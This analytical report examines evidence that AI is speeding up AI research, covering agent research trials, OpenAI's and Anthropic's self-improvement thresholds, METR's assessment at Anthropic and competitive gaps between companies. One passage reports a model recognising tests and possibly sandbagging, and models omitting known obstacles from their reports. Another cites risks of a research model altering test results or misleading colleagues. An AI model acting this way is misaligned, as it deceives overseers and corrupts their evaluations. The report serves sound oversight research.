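The software around the model may have held it back. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-detection project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, the company's own software for agents. That agent improved on the earlier work by using a real set of shifted data, but its experiments were weak and it made no new contribution. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

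After pilot runs went badly, the team also tried a small exercise in AI improving AI, asking Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, to redesign the agents' instructions and tools. Fable 5 made sweeping changes based on a single result, and none seemed to fix the underlying problems.

The sample is very small, with two papers and five runs, including two pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative findings. They also had only six days, much less than the original authors spent, but they left hours and money unused, so more of both probably wouldn't have helped much.

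The team's views are another reason for caution. It includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will take decades to transform society, and the team acknowledges in the paper that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The team published the reviews and material from the runs so that others could check its interpretation, and the verdicts were clear-cut. The experiment's age is probably a bigger limitation, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

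Other teams have sent AI-written papers through ordinary peer review, with somewhat better results. The Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop in 2025, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Intology's system Zochi had a paper accepted at ACL, a major natural language processing conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

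Kirgis and colleagues consider the acceptance of AI-generated papers weak evidence. Generating papers is cheap, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a repeat of the process would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

### Tasks that a program can score

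Agents do much better when a computer can measure success. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on an automated weak-to-strong researcher, a group of agents working in parallel on an AI safety problem. People may one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves, so researchers study this in miniature by using a weaker model to train a stronger one. The agents looked for better ways to do this and were scored on how well the stronger model performed afterwards. As Kirgis and colleagues note, the agents beat the human researchers, though the comparison was limited.

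Anthropic also gives its models a program that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in 2025 to about 52 times in 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

The improvement is large, but it may not carry over to the code that AI companies use for their largest models. Expert engineers have already spent years tuning that code, and a big speed-up is possible only if the original code is slow. The test also holds the task constant while the AI improves, so it doesn't measure the returns to research effort, meaning how quickly gains shrink as AI keeps working on the same code.

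Some experiments even close a small version of the self-improvement loop:

- **Darwin Gödel Machine.** Coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system keeps new versions according to their scores on programming tests. Parts of the search process never change.
- **AIDE2.** This system, from the company Weco, edits the tools and instructions of an AI that runs experiments, and keeps the changes that score better on separate tests.
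- **NanoGPT speedrun.** Agents search for faster ways to train a small language model. The company Prime Intellect reports that they did better than its human baseline.

In each case people chose how to score the results before the agents began. An agent can then make many attempts and keep whatever works, without knowing in advance which ideas are good. The agents in the shadow evaluations had no such score, so they had to judge for themselves whether a poor result meant that the idea was wrong or that the experiment was too small.

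### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

In July 2026, none of OpenAI's three new models reached its High threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Four months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model it has made available to outsiders that reaches this threshold. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also covers GPT-6.2 Sol, which did not reach it.

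The threshold comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. In the April 2025 version, a model counts as High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what the researchers had in 2024. The next level, Critical, requires fully automated AI research, or progress about five times as fast as in 2024 that lasts for several months. Because High is defined by help for human researchers, a model could reach it long before AI could replace them.

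Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews AI companies' safety documents on his blog thezvi, lists the five tests that OpenAI used:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, using its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program that runs faster on an OpenAI chip than a reference version and gives the same output |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy |
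| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an already trained model on a given task, within a fixed budget of time and compute |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a model from competition data that makes good predictions on examples it has not seen |

All five tests have a correct answer or a number to improve, the kind of task on which agents already did well. None requires the model to choose a research question or decide when to abandon an idea. The tests fit the threshold, which is about engineering help, so OpenAI's rating doesn't conflict with the rejections in the shadow evaluations.

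Mowshowitz calls the gain on NanoGPT a huge jump and a sign of how quickly AI can go from slightly helpful to very helpful at a task. He thinks the five tests are incomplete but good enough when combined with OpenAI's experience of using the model internally. He also notes that Astra and Sol score almost the same on OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, despite large differences on other tests. Two models with similar general ability may therefore differ a lot in how much they help with research.

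Two of OpenAI's other findings make the results harder to interpret. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz suspects that it held back on some of the biology tests, and if it did the same on research tasks, its scores would understate its ability. Both GPT-6.2 models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A manager who gets an incomplete report has to redo some of the checking, which uses up part of the time the AI saved.

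In its own risk analysis, OpenAI says that a model working on research could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead its human colleagues about an experiment. The damage might look like ordinary work and carry over into the next model. In a self-improvement loop, errors can build up across generations, as gains can.

### Whether judgement keeps the loop open

If people still decide which results to pursue, they limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight for engineering and two for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents did all the engineering instantly, the project would still take two weeks, a fivefold speed-up. For the 25-fold speed-up that AI 2027 assumes for a superhuman AI researcher, human decisions could take up no more than 4 percent of the original ten weeks.

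Agents might get around this limit by trying more ideas. If testing an idea costs almost nothing, a company can test a thousand and needs less skill at guessing which will work. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, were one of the most valuable advances in the field, and an agent could write and test them in minutes. Testing many ideas works best for improvements that show up in small, quick experiments. It works less well when the only reliable test is a large training run, because a company can afford few of those and someone has to choose which ideas to test.

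Companies might also train AI to have better judgement. The AI reviewers kept rejecting the agents' drafts, often for the same reasons as the human experts, though one of the outside review tools recommended accepting early drafts. If AI can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts as a training signal, much as they now use programs that check answers in mathematics. But the reviewers in these experiments were given only bad papers, so the results don't show whether they recognised poor work or rejected almost everything. A simple test would be to give the same reviewers the original human papers mixed in with the agents' attempts.

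It is also unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that companies may make much of their progress by improving well-defined measures, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard. In that case, agents could speed up a large part of the work even if they never wrote a good conference paper. A feedback loop that makes AI cheaper to train and run could start well before one that finds new kinds of AI, but it would probably reach diminishing returns sooner.

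### From one task to a whole company

METR studied people using AI on their own tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues studied agents working almost alone. AI companies fall between the two. Their researchers choose the questions, agents run the experiments, and the researchers review the results and redirect the work. This could be far more productive than either, because a good researcher might have noticed in a few minutes that the data-detection agent was giving up too early. Measuring the combined effect requires data from the companies.

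Small tests also leave out competition for chips. Each agent in the shadow evaluations had its own budget. Inside a company, a badly designed experiment by one agent would delay the others, so an agent that wastes compute on weak ideas might slow research down even if its labour were free.

The experiments give only indirect evidence about whether one company could pull ahead. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI handled the engineering but failed at similar decisions, which suggests that the two companies are at roughly the same stage and that neither has much of a head start in automating research. But outsiders can test only what the companies let them use. Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not run their main test on its strongest model. OpenAI, by contrast, has released a model that meets its High threshold, and customers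 can use it to speed up their own AI research.

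## Measurements of research speed inside the AI companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish figures on how much of their research AI now does. Unlike the experiments, these figures cover skilled people directing many agents on real projects. But most of them measure how much work is done, while a takeoff depends on how fast the models improve.

### What the companies count

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude had produced more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024.

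The 80 percent figure shows who wrote the code. A researcher can spend an hour describing a change, reading the result and sending it back for repairs without writing any of the code, so the figure is consistent with saving a lot of time or almost none. Code per person is closer to a measure of output, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more research.

In September Anthropic added an index of who leads the work. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as leading 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. If Claude finished its 26 percent instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole would take 74 percent as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The real effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead.

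The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted on thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research would be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A few months of ratings are weak support for that forecast, especially if the last parts of the job are the hardest to automate.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI's next target is a full AI researcher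 by March 2028, and it claims strong progress. The intern milestone is defined by the kind of task a system can do, so a company could reach it whether its research was running 10 percent faster or three times faster.

### From eight times the code to faster research

In mid-2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much more research would result from writing eight times as much code. He presented the result as his own opinion, noted that colleagues disagreed, and warned that Claude had checked the math but no other person had.

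He starts with a researcher who splits the day between coding and other work, and uses the Cobb-Douglas formula Y = C^β × N^(1−β). Y is research output, C is code, N is other work, and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. If N stays the same and code rises M-fold, research output rises M^β-fold. For a researcher who spent half the day coding before AI and now produces eight times the code, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This factor, M^β, is the labour uplift, the amount by which AI multiplies the effective work of researchers.

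The formula assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between coding and other work. The answer hardly changes with this number, though it is very sensitive to the elasticity between researchers and experiment compute. If code can't replace other work, researchers soon have all the code they need and turn to other work, so code rises eightfold only if AI has made each hour of coding vastly more productive. If code can easily replace other work, researchers spend much more of their time coding, and a modest hourly speed-up is enough.

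| Elasticity between coding and other work | Hourly coding speed-up needed for eight times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5 percent | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17 percent | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50 percent | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83 percent | 2.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95 percent | 3.1 |

This is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when output rises by a factor of e², or 7.4. The eightfold rise is also evidence against a strict bottleneck within a researcher's day. With an elasticity of zero, code output could at most double, however fast coding became. Kwa thinks an elasticity below 0.5 is implausible, because it would mean Anthropic's staff spend almost no time on code.

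A bigger problem is that developers write more lines for the same task when they use AI. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa divides the eightfold rise by a rough central estimate of 1.83, which leaves 4.4 times the code. He then assumes that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, and estimates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. People also ask agents for things they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

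He doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, so the later increases probably reflect more work. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. AI also helps with reading, planning and writing, and if it made that work just 1.3 times as productive, an uplift of 2.8 would become 3.2.

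Kwa then converts labour uplift into research speed with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the speed-up is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. An uplift of 2.8 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. The 1.77 figure is consistent with the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, in which Anthropic called its speed-up "well short" of a sustained doubling caused by AI. Nobody has measured the weights of 0.55 and 0.45, which are a judgement.

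### Asking the staff

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes one demanding reading of the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in March 2026. On this reading, Anthropic would be equally willing to keep its AI or to give it up for staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as code. The paper's author thought this was very unlikely to be true.

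When METR surveyed technical workers, the median speed-up they reported was threefold, but the median gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times. A worker can honestly report a large speed-up that adds little value, for example by building a minor tool five times as fast. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027.

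METR had already objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In a review published that May, METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small, its answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly for takeoff, Anthropic had considered only full automation and overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before that point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the risk report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public could not see.

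### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on a company's research speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined internal data, questioned employees, and met frequently with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring acceleration.

thezvi quotes a summary of what they could see. It includes:

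- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- the history of efficiency gains in pre-training and reinforcement learning
- training compute by area, and spending on running AI agents
- staff numbers, and which employees Anthropic credits with which advances
- surveys of how much AI helps each team
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded the most sensitive topics

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The company made as much progress over the past year as it did from October 2023 to October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

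METR's overall judgement is less precise than the measurement. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the project's staff hold this view, though they still disagree somewhat. They had reason to expect a smaller speedup, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute mean that a marked acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in other inputs.

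The result depends heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. In the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 because it added newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. On thezvi, Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models can see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The last few points on a line strongly affect its slope, so a strong or weak result from one unreleased model could shift the estimate noticeably.

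### How much of the doubling comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, a figure Infobae reports with a warning about the uncertainty. METR thinks other causes played a large role when progress first sped up in late 2025.

If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached about 1.18 times the old pace without AI. AI then multiplies the pace of progress by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, rather than 1.9.

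Mowshowitz considers Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, whose multiplier counts only software progress. Suppose software and compute each supplied half of AI progress before the acceleration. If compute kept its old pace, software has to run 2.8 times as fast for total progress to run 1.9 times as fast. The scenario reaches a multiplier of 3 in January 2027, which puts Anthropic about three months ahead. But without the non-AI causes, AI makes software progress only about 2 times as fast. The scenario's OpenBrain has roughly that multiplier in the second half of 2026, so on this reading Anthropic is close to the scenario's schedule.

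AI achieves this speedup mostly by assisting people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions still mattered less, with some signs that they would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents did all the engineering but failed at the judgement. A company can apparently double its research pace while people still choose the direction of the research.

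A doubled pace doesn't show that the feedback loop can sustain itself, because a one-time boost to research labour could double the pace even with an r below 1. A pace that kept rising with each generation of models would be a sign of a self-sustaining loop. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further, and it saw no obstacle in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident in that assessment, because its understanding of the obstacles changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

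### What could make 1.9 wrong

The index favors tasks that are easy to check. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe these as tasks that a program or a language model can grade, as opposed to messy ones that are harder to define. Companies train their models with rewards from such tasks. A developer that spends more on training environments resembling the benchmarks would see its index rise faster, though its models might improve much less at deciding what a failed experiment means. If the acceleration is confined to checkable work, it is weak evidence of progress in the skill that held back the agents in the shadow evaluations.

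METR's comparison also makes the recent pace look faster if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, and METR lists reasons to suspect that it was. Anthropic was a young company for part of that period, and a baseline drawn from its own models would be distorted if the company was catching up or falling behind.

METR also gives reasons why 1.9 could be too low. Growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, and AI keeps taking over more research tasks. An estimate averaged over a full year will be lower than the current rate if that rate is still rising.

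### Cotra's argument for a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have helped researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her steps are:

1. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better algorithms, the other part of effective compute, must account for the whole acceleration. They would need to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. She widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are both uncertain.
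2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiment compute, which she treats as equally important in a Cobb-Douglas formula. Since labour then has an exponent of one half, its uplift must be the square of the software speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas faster. Human staff still grow at the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to hold the new pace. After several months she puts the necessary uplift at about 10.

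Cotra stresses that making each researcher ten times as fast helps far more than hiring ten times as many, because extra people get in one another's way. She notes that staff at Anthropic report an uplift of about 12x. She argues that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The squaring in step 2 makes the answer very sensitive to its inputs. The table keeps the assumption that software supplied half of earlier progress, and varies the pace of progress and the weight of labour in research.

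| Total pace of progress | Software pace needed | Uplift if labour's weight is 0.55 | Uplift if it is 0.5 | Uplift if it is one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 6.5 | 8 | 22 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 19 | 25 | 125 |

METR would not be surprised by any pace in the left-hand column, and researchers have proposed all three weights. So the same evidence is compatible with an uplift of 2 or of 100. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the middle of the year matches the top row. If a fifth of the acceleration has other causes, the middle figure of 8 drops to about 4.

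The third step has the opposite effect, and Cotra's allowance for it looks too small on her own assumptions. By the definition of r, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of cumulative research, whatever the value of r. Suppose cumulative research used to triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. For software to improve 2.8 times as fast for a year, cumulative research would have to grow by a factor of 3^2.8, or about 22. That takes about ten times as much new research as the old trend would have supplied. If labour has a weight of one half and experiment compute stays on its old path, the average labour uplift over the year would have to be about 100. Keeping up that pace for only six months would require an average uplift of about 25, and for three months about 13.

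Nobody at Anthropic claims a hundredfold uplift, so at least one assumption must be wrong. Other causes may explain much of the year's progress, as METR believes they did in late 2025. The index may overstate real progress. Or AI may do more than add labour, because agents that catch bugs before a run starts and stop hopeless experiments early would let the same chips do more useful testing. Doubling the useful work from each chip would by itself halve the labour uplift that Cotra's formula requires.

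That third possibility would matter for the dispute about compute. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiment compute were 0.5, with equal weight on each, unlimited labour could only double the pace of software progress, and Anthropic's pace would already be at or above that limit. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of near zero would be even harder to reconcile with METR's finding. But METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute, and its published conclusions don't rule out that Anthropic shifted chips towards experiments during 2026.

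The agreement with the staff's figure of 12 is weak support. That figure comes from informal Slack polls about the strongest internal model. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the company's. The answers are also double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. If staff overestimate by as much as the developers in METR's first trial did, the true figure would be 8. The trend in the answers is probably more informative than their level, because a constant exaggeration would not change it.

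Cotra's central claim holds up in a weaker form. Doubling total progress requires a larger speed-up in software and a still larger one in labour, unless the gain came from compute or data. A tenfold speed-up in labour is a reasonable middle guess, but every step behind it is uncertain, and it is four times Kwa's estimate from a few months earlier. The extrapolation to superintelligence within a year needs much more support, because it assumes that the uplift keeps growing faster than the research gets harder.

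### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has its own test for this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets the safety rules that apply as its models become more capable. Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, under which AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if two conditions hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects that capabilities are advancing twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
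- This is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's statements about this threshold changed quickly in the second half of the year. In its public risk report in August, the company said that the speed-up from AI was considerable but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

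In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also judged that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

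In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra believes it already has.

The documents differ partly because they serve different purposes, neither of which encourages a neutral estimate. A company that sells shares has to warn investors about risks, which favours phrases such as "may imminently". A system card explains why a model is safe to release, and crossing a threshold would bring new obligations.

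The two conditions are also stricter than METR's measurement. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, while the baseline in Anthropic's policy is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If METR's earlier period was unusually slow, as METR suspects it might have been, progress could be twice as fast as METR's baseline but less than twice as fast as Anthropic's. AI must also have caused the speed-up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and a fifth of the increase has other causes, it counts as a doubling only if Anthropic credits AI with nearly all of the increase. But the condition includes the word "plausibly", and with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 it is hard to argue that a doubling caused by AI is implausible.

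For the question of takeoff, the change over time matters more than whether the true figure is above or below 2. Anthropic went from "well short" of a doubling in April to "may imminently meet" one in November. Research that sped up that much in seven months could be moving very fast a year later, or it could have used up the easy gains from coding agents. One year of data isn't enough to tell which.

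### Redactions and rivals

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI and the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR, which had submitted about 100 pages, could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and which findings this affected. Anthropic also turned down a small number of METR's requests for data. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

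METR's independence is somewhat reassuring. It takes donations and no payment from AI companies, although they give it access and let it use their models for free. Its staff found more acceleration than they expected, and thezvi records that Greenblatt had forecast only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Still, the public evidence consists of an index built by the company METR was examining, interviews with that company's employees, and a summary of data that other researchers cannot analyse. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and a doubling of its pace may appeal to investors.

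Outsiders may learn more in future. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal tools, similar to what its own risk staff have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR can publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of information such as customer data and certain details of model architecture. McCandlish also promised a report in which Anthropic will analyze its own research speed and its position against the threshold.

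He defended the redactions by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". If that is right, the speed-up depends partly on know-how that a rival could copy from a written description. Secrecy would then preserve a lead, though one departing employee could shrink it. If the speed-up instead came simply from staff using a strong model heavily, any company with a comparable model would get the same boost. Anthropic has a commercial reason to describe its methods as valuable, so its claim is not conclusive.

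METR examined only Anthropic and has not measured whether research at OpenAI or Google DeepMind has sped up by the same amount. If all three had doubled their pace together, the gaps in capability between them would stay the same but take half as long to cover, so a six-month lead would shrink to three months. Unreleased models also make the companies harder to compare from outside. Model 2 finished training in July and Anthropic still had not released it in early November, so a ranking of public models could miss about four months of the company's progress, at twice the earlier pace.

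## How far apart the companies are, and how fast advances spread

METR measured how fast one company was moving, but a local takeoff depends on the gap between companies. In November 2026 the leaders were very close. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on the ECI, according to thezvi. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on a separate index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, and took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. GPT-6.2 Astra then entered that index in second place, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

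No company led on everything. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores, in percent:

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9 | 65.5 | 61.2 |
| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4 | 41.4 | 53.9 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (scientific research) | 74.6 | 68.1 | 64.8 |
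| RoboDojo (controlling a simulated robot) | 64.9 | 29.8 | |

The previous version of Fable scored only 27.6 percent on the robot test, so a company can open a wide gap in one skill with a single release. The comparison leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beats the most powerful Fable on a test of multistep professional work.

### How often the lead has changed

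Epoch AI used the ECI to work out which model had the highest score on each day since March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, and no later model has led for 100. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader.

The seven-week figure understates how long a company stays ahead, because the model that takes the lead often comes from the company that already had it. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until o1 replaced it and led for 98 more, so OpenAI was ahead for over six months. On the same scores, OpenAI had the top model for all but about three weeks between June 2025 and June 2026. Globaia, a website that plots Epoch AI's data, counts 12 changes of lead between companies since GPT-4, or roughly one every three or four months.

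Some of these changes are too small to mean much. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by one point, Anthropic's first lead in the ECI since 2024. Epoch AI recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks and models, and within weeks GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again by 0.3 points. Each model's margin of error spans more than ten points.

OpenAI's long period in the lead is a modest test of whether a lead helps a company pull further ahead. In early October 2025 its best model was 3.6 points ahead of Anthropic's and 4.3 ahead of Google's. By mid-June 2026 it was 0.3 ahead of Anthropic's and 6.2 ahead of Google's. Google took the lead on the Artificial Analysis index that autumn. OpenAI's lead didn't compound, but AI was helping research much less than it would in a takeoff.

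Between October and June, Anthropic's best public score rose by 14.2 points and OpenAI's by 10.8, so Anthropic moved about 1.3 times as fast. METR found that the company's pace of progress had roughly doubled, but on thezvi, Mowshowitz sees at least some chance that the change in Anthropic's trend is an artefact of catching up in capabilities and resources. If he is right, part of the acceleration is convergence between companies rather than one company breaking away.

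### How far behind the followers are

A gap in points is hard to interpret, so the table converts it into time. For each company's best model in mid-June 2026, it gives the month when a model from any company first scored higher. The months are calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

| Company | Best score | First beaten in | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 161.3 | | Leader |
| Anthropic | 161.0 | April 2026 | 2 months |
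| Google | 155.1 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| Meta | 154.6 | December 2025 | 6 months |
| Alibaba | 153.2 | November 2025 | 7 months |
| Z.ai | 152.7 | November 2025 | 7 months |
| Moonshot | 151.4 | November 2025 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek | 149.7 | August 2025 | 10 months |

A company looks further behind just before it releases a new model, as Google did here, so averages over longer periods are more reliable than a single month's ranking. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that DeepSeek put V4 three to six months behind the frontier when it released the model in April 2026. But on the ECI, V4 scored slightly below GPT-5, which was then eight and a half months old.

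Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matter for concentration because a leader can't take them back. Epoch AI measured how far the best of them trailed the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

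This test is generous to the followers, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5 percent of recalculations with resampled data. If its best-estimate score must exceed the leader's, the delay is six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why even these figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. The leading companies also hold back some of their best models, so those models aren't in the index.

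### Leads that public scores miss

In late April 2026, the ECI put OpenAI about five points ahead of Anthropic, or nearly four months of progress at the previous year's rate. But Anthropic already had Claude Mythos Preview, available only to selected partners. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not released an official score for it, though outsiders estimated that it was on trend. The two companies may therefore have been about level, even though the index showed a clear lead for OpenAI.

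Tests of hacking ability allow a better comparison for that month because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, had results for both companies. Transformer reports that the institute rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model on individual cyber tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. It seemed about as good as Mythos at carrying out an attack, or slightly worse. Anthropic, which was withholding Mythos from the public as too dangerous, had announced it that same month, so any lead the company had in this skill lasted weeks. But this is one skill, and the institute can test an unreleased model only if its developer provides access.

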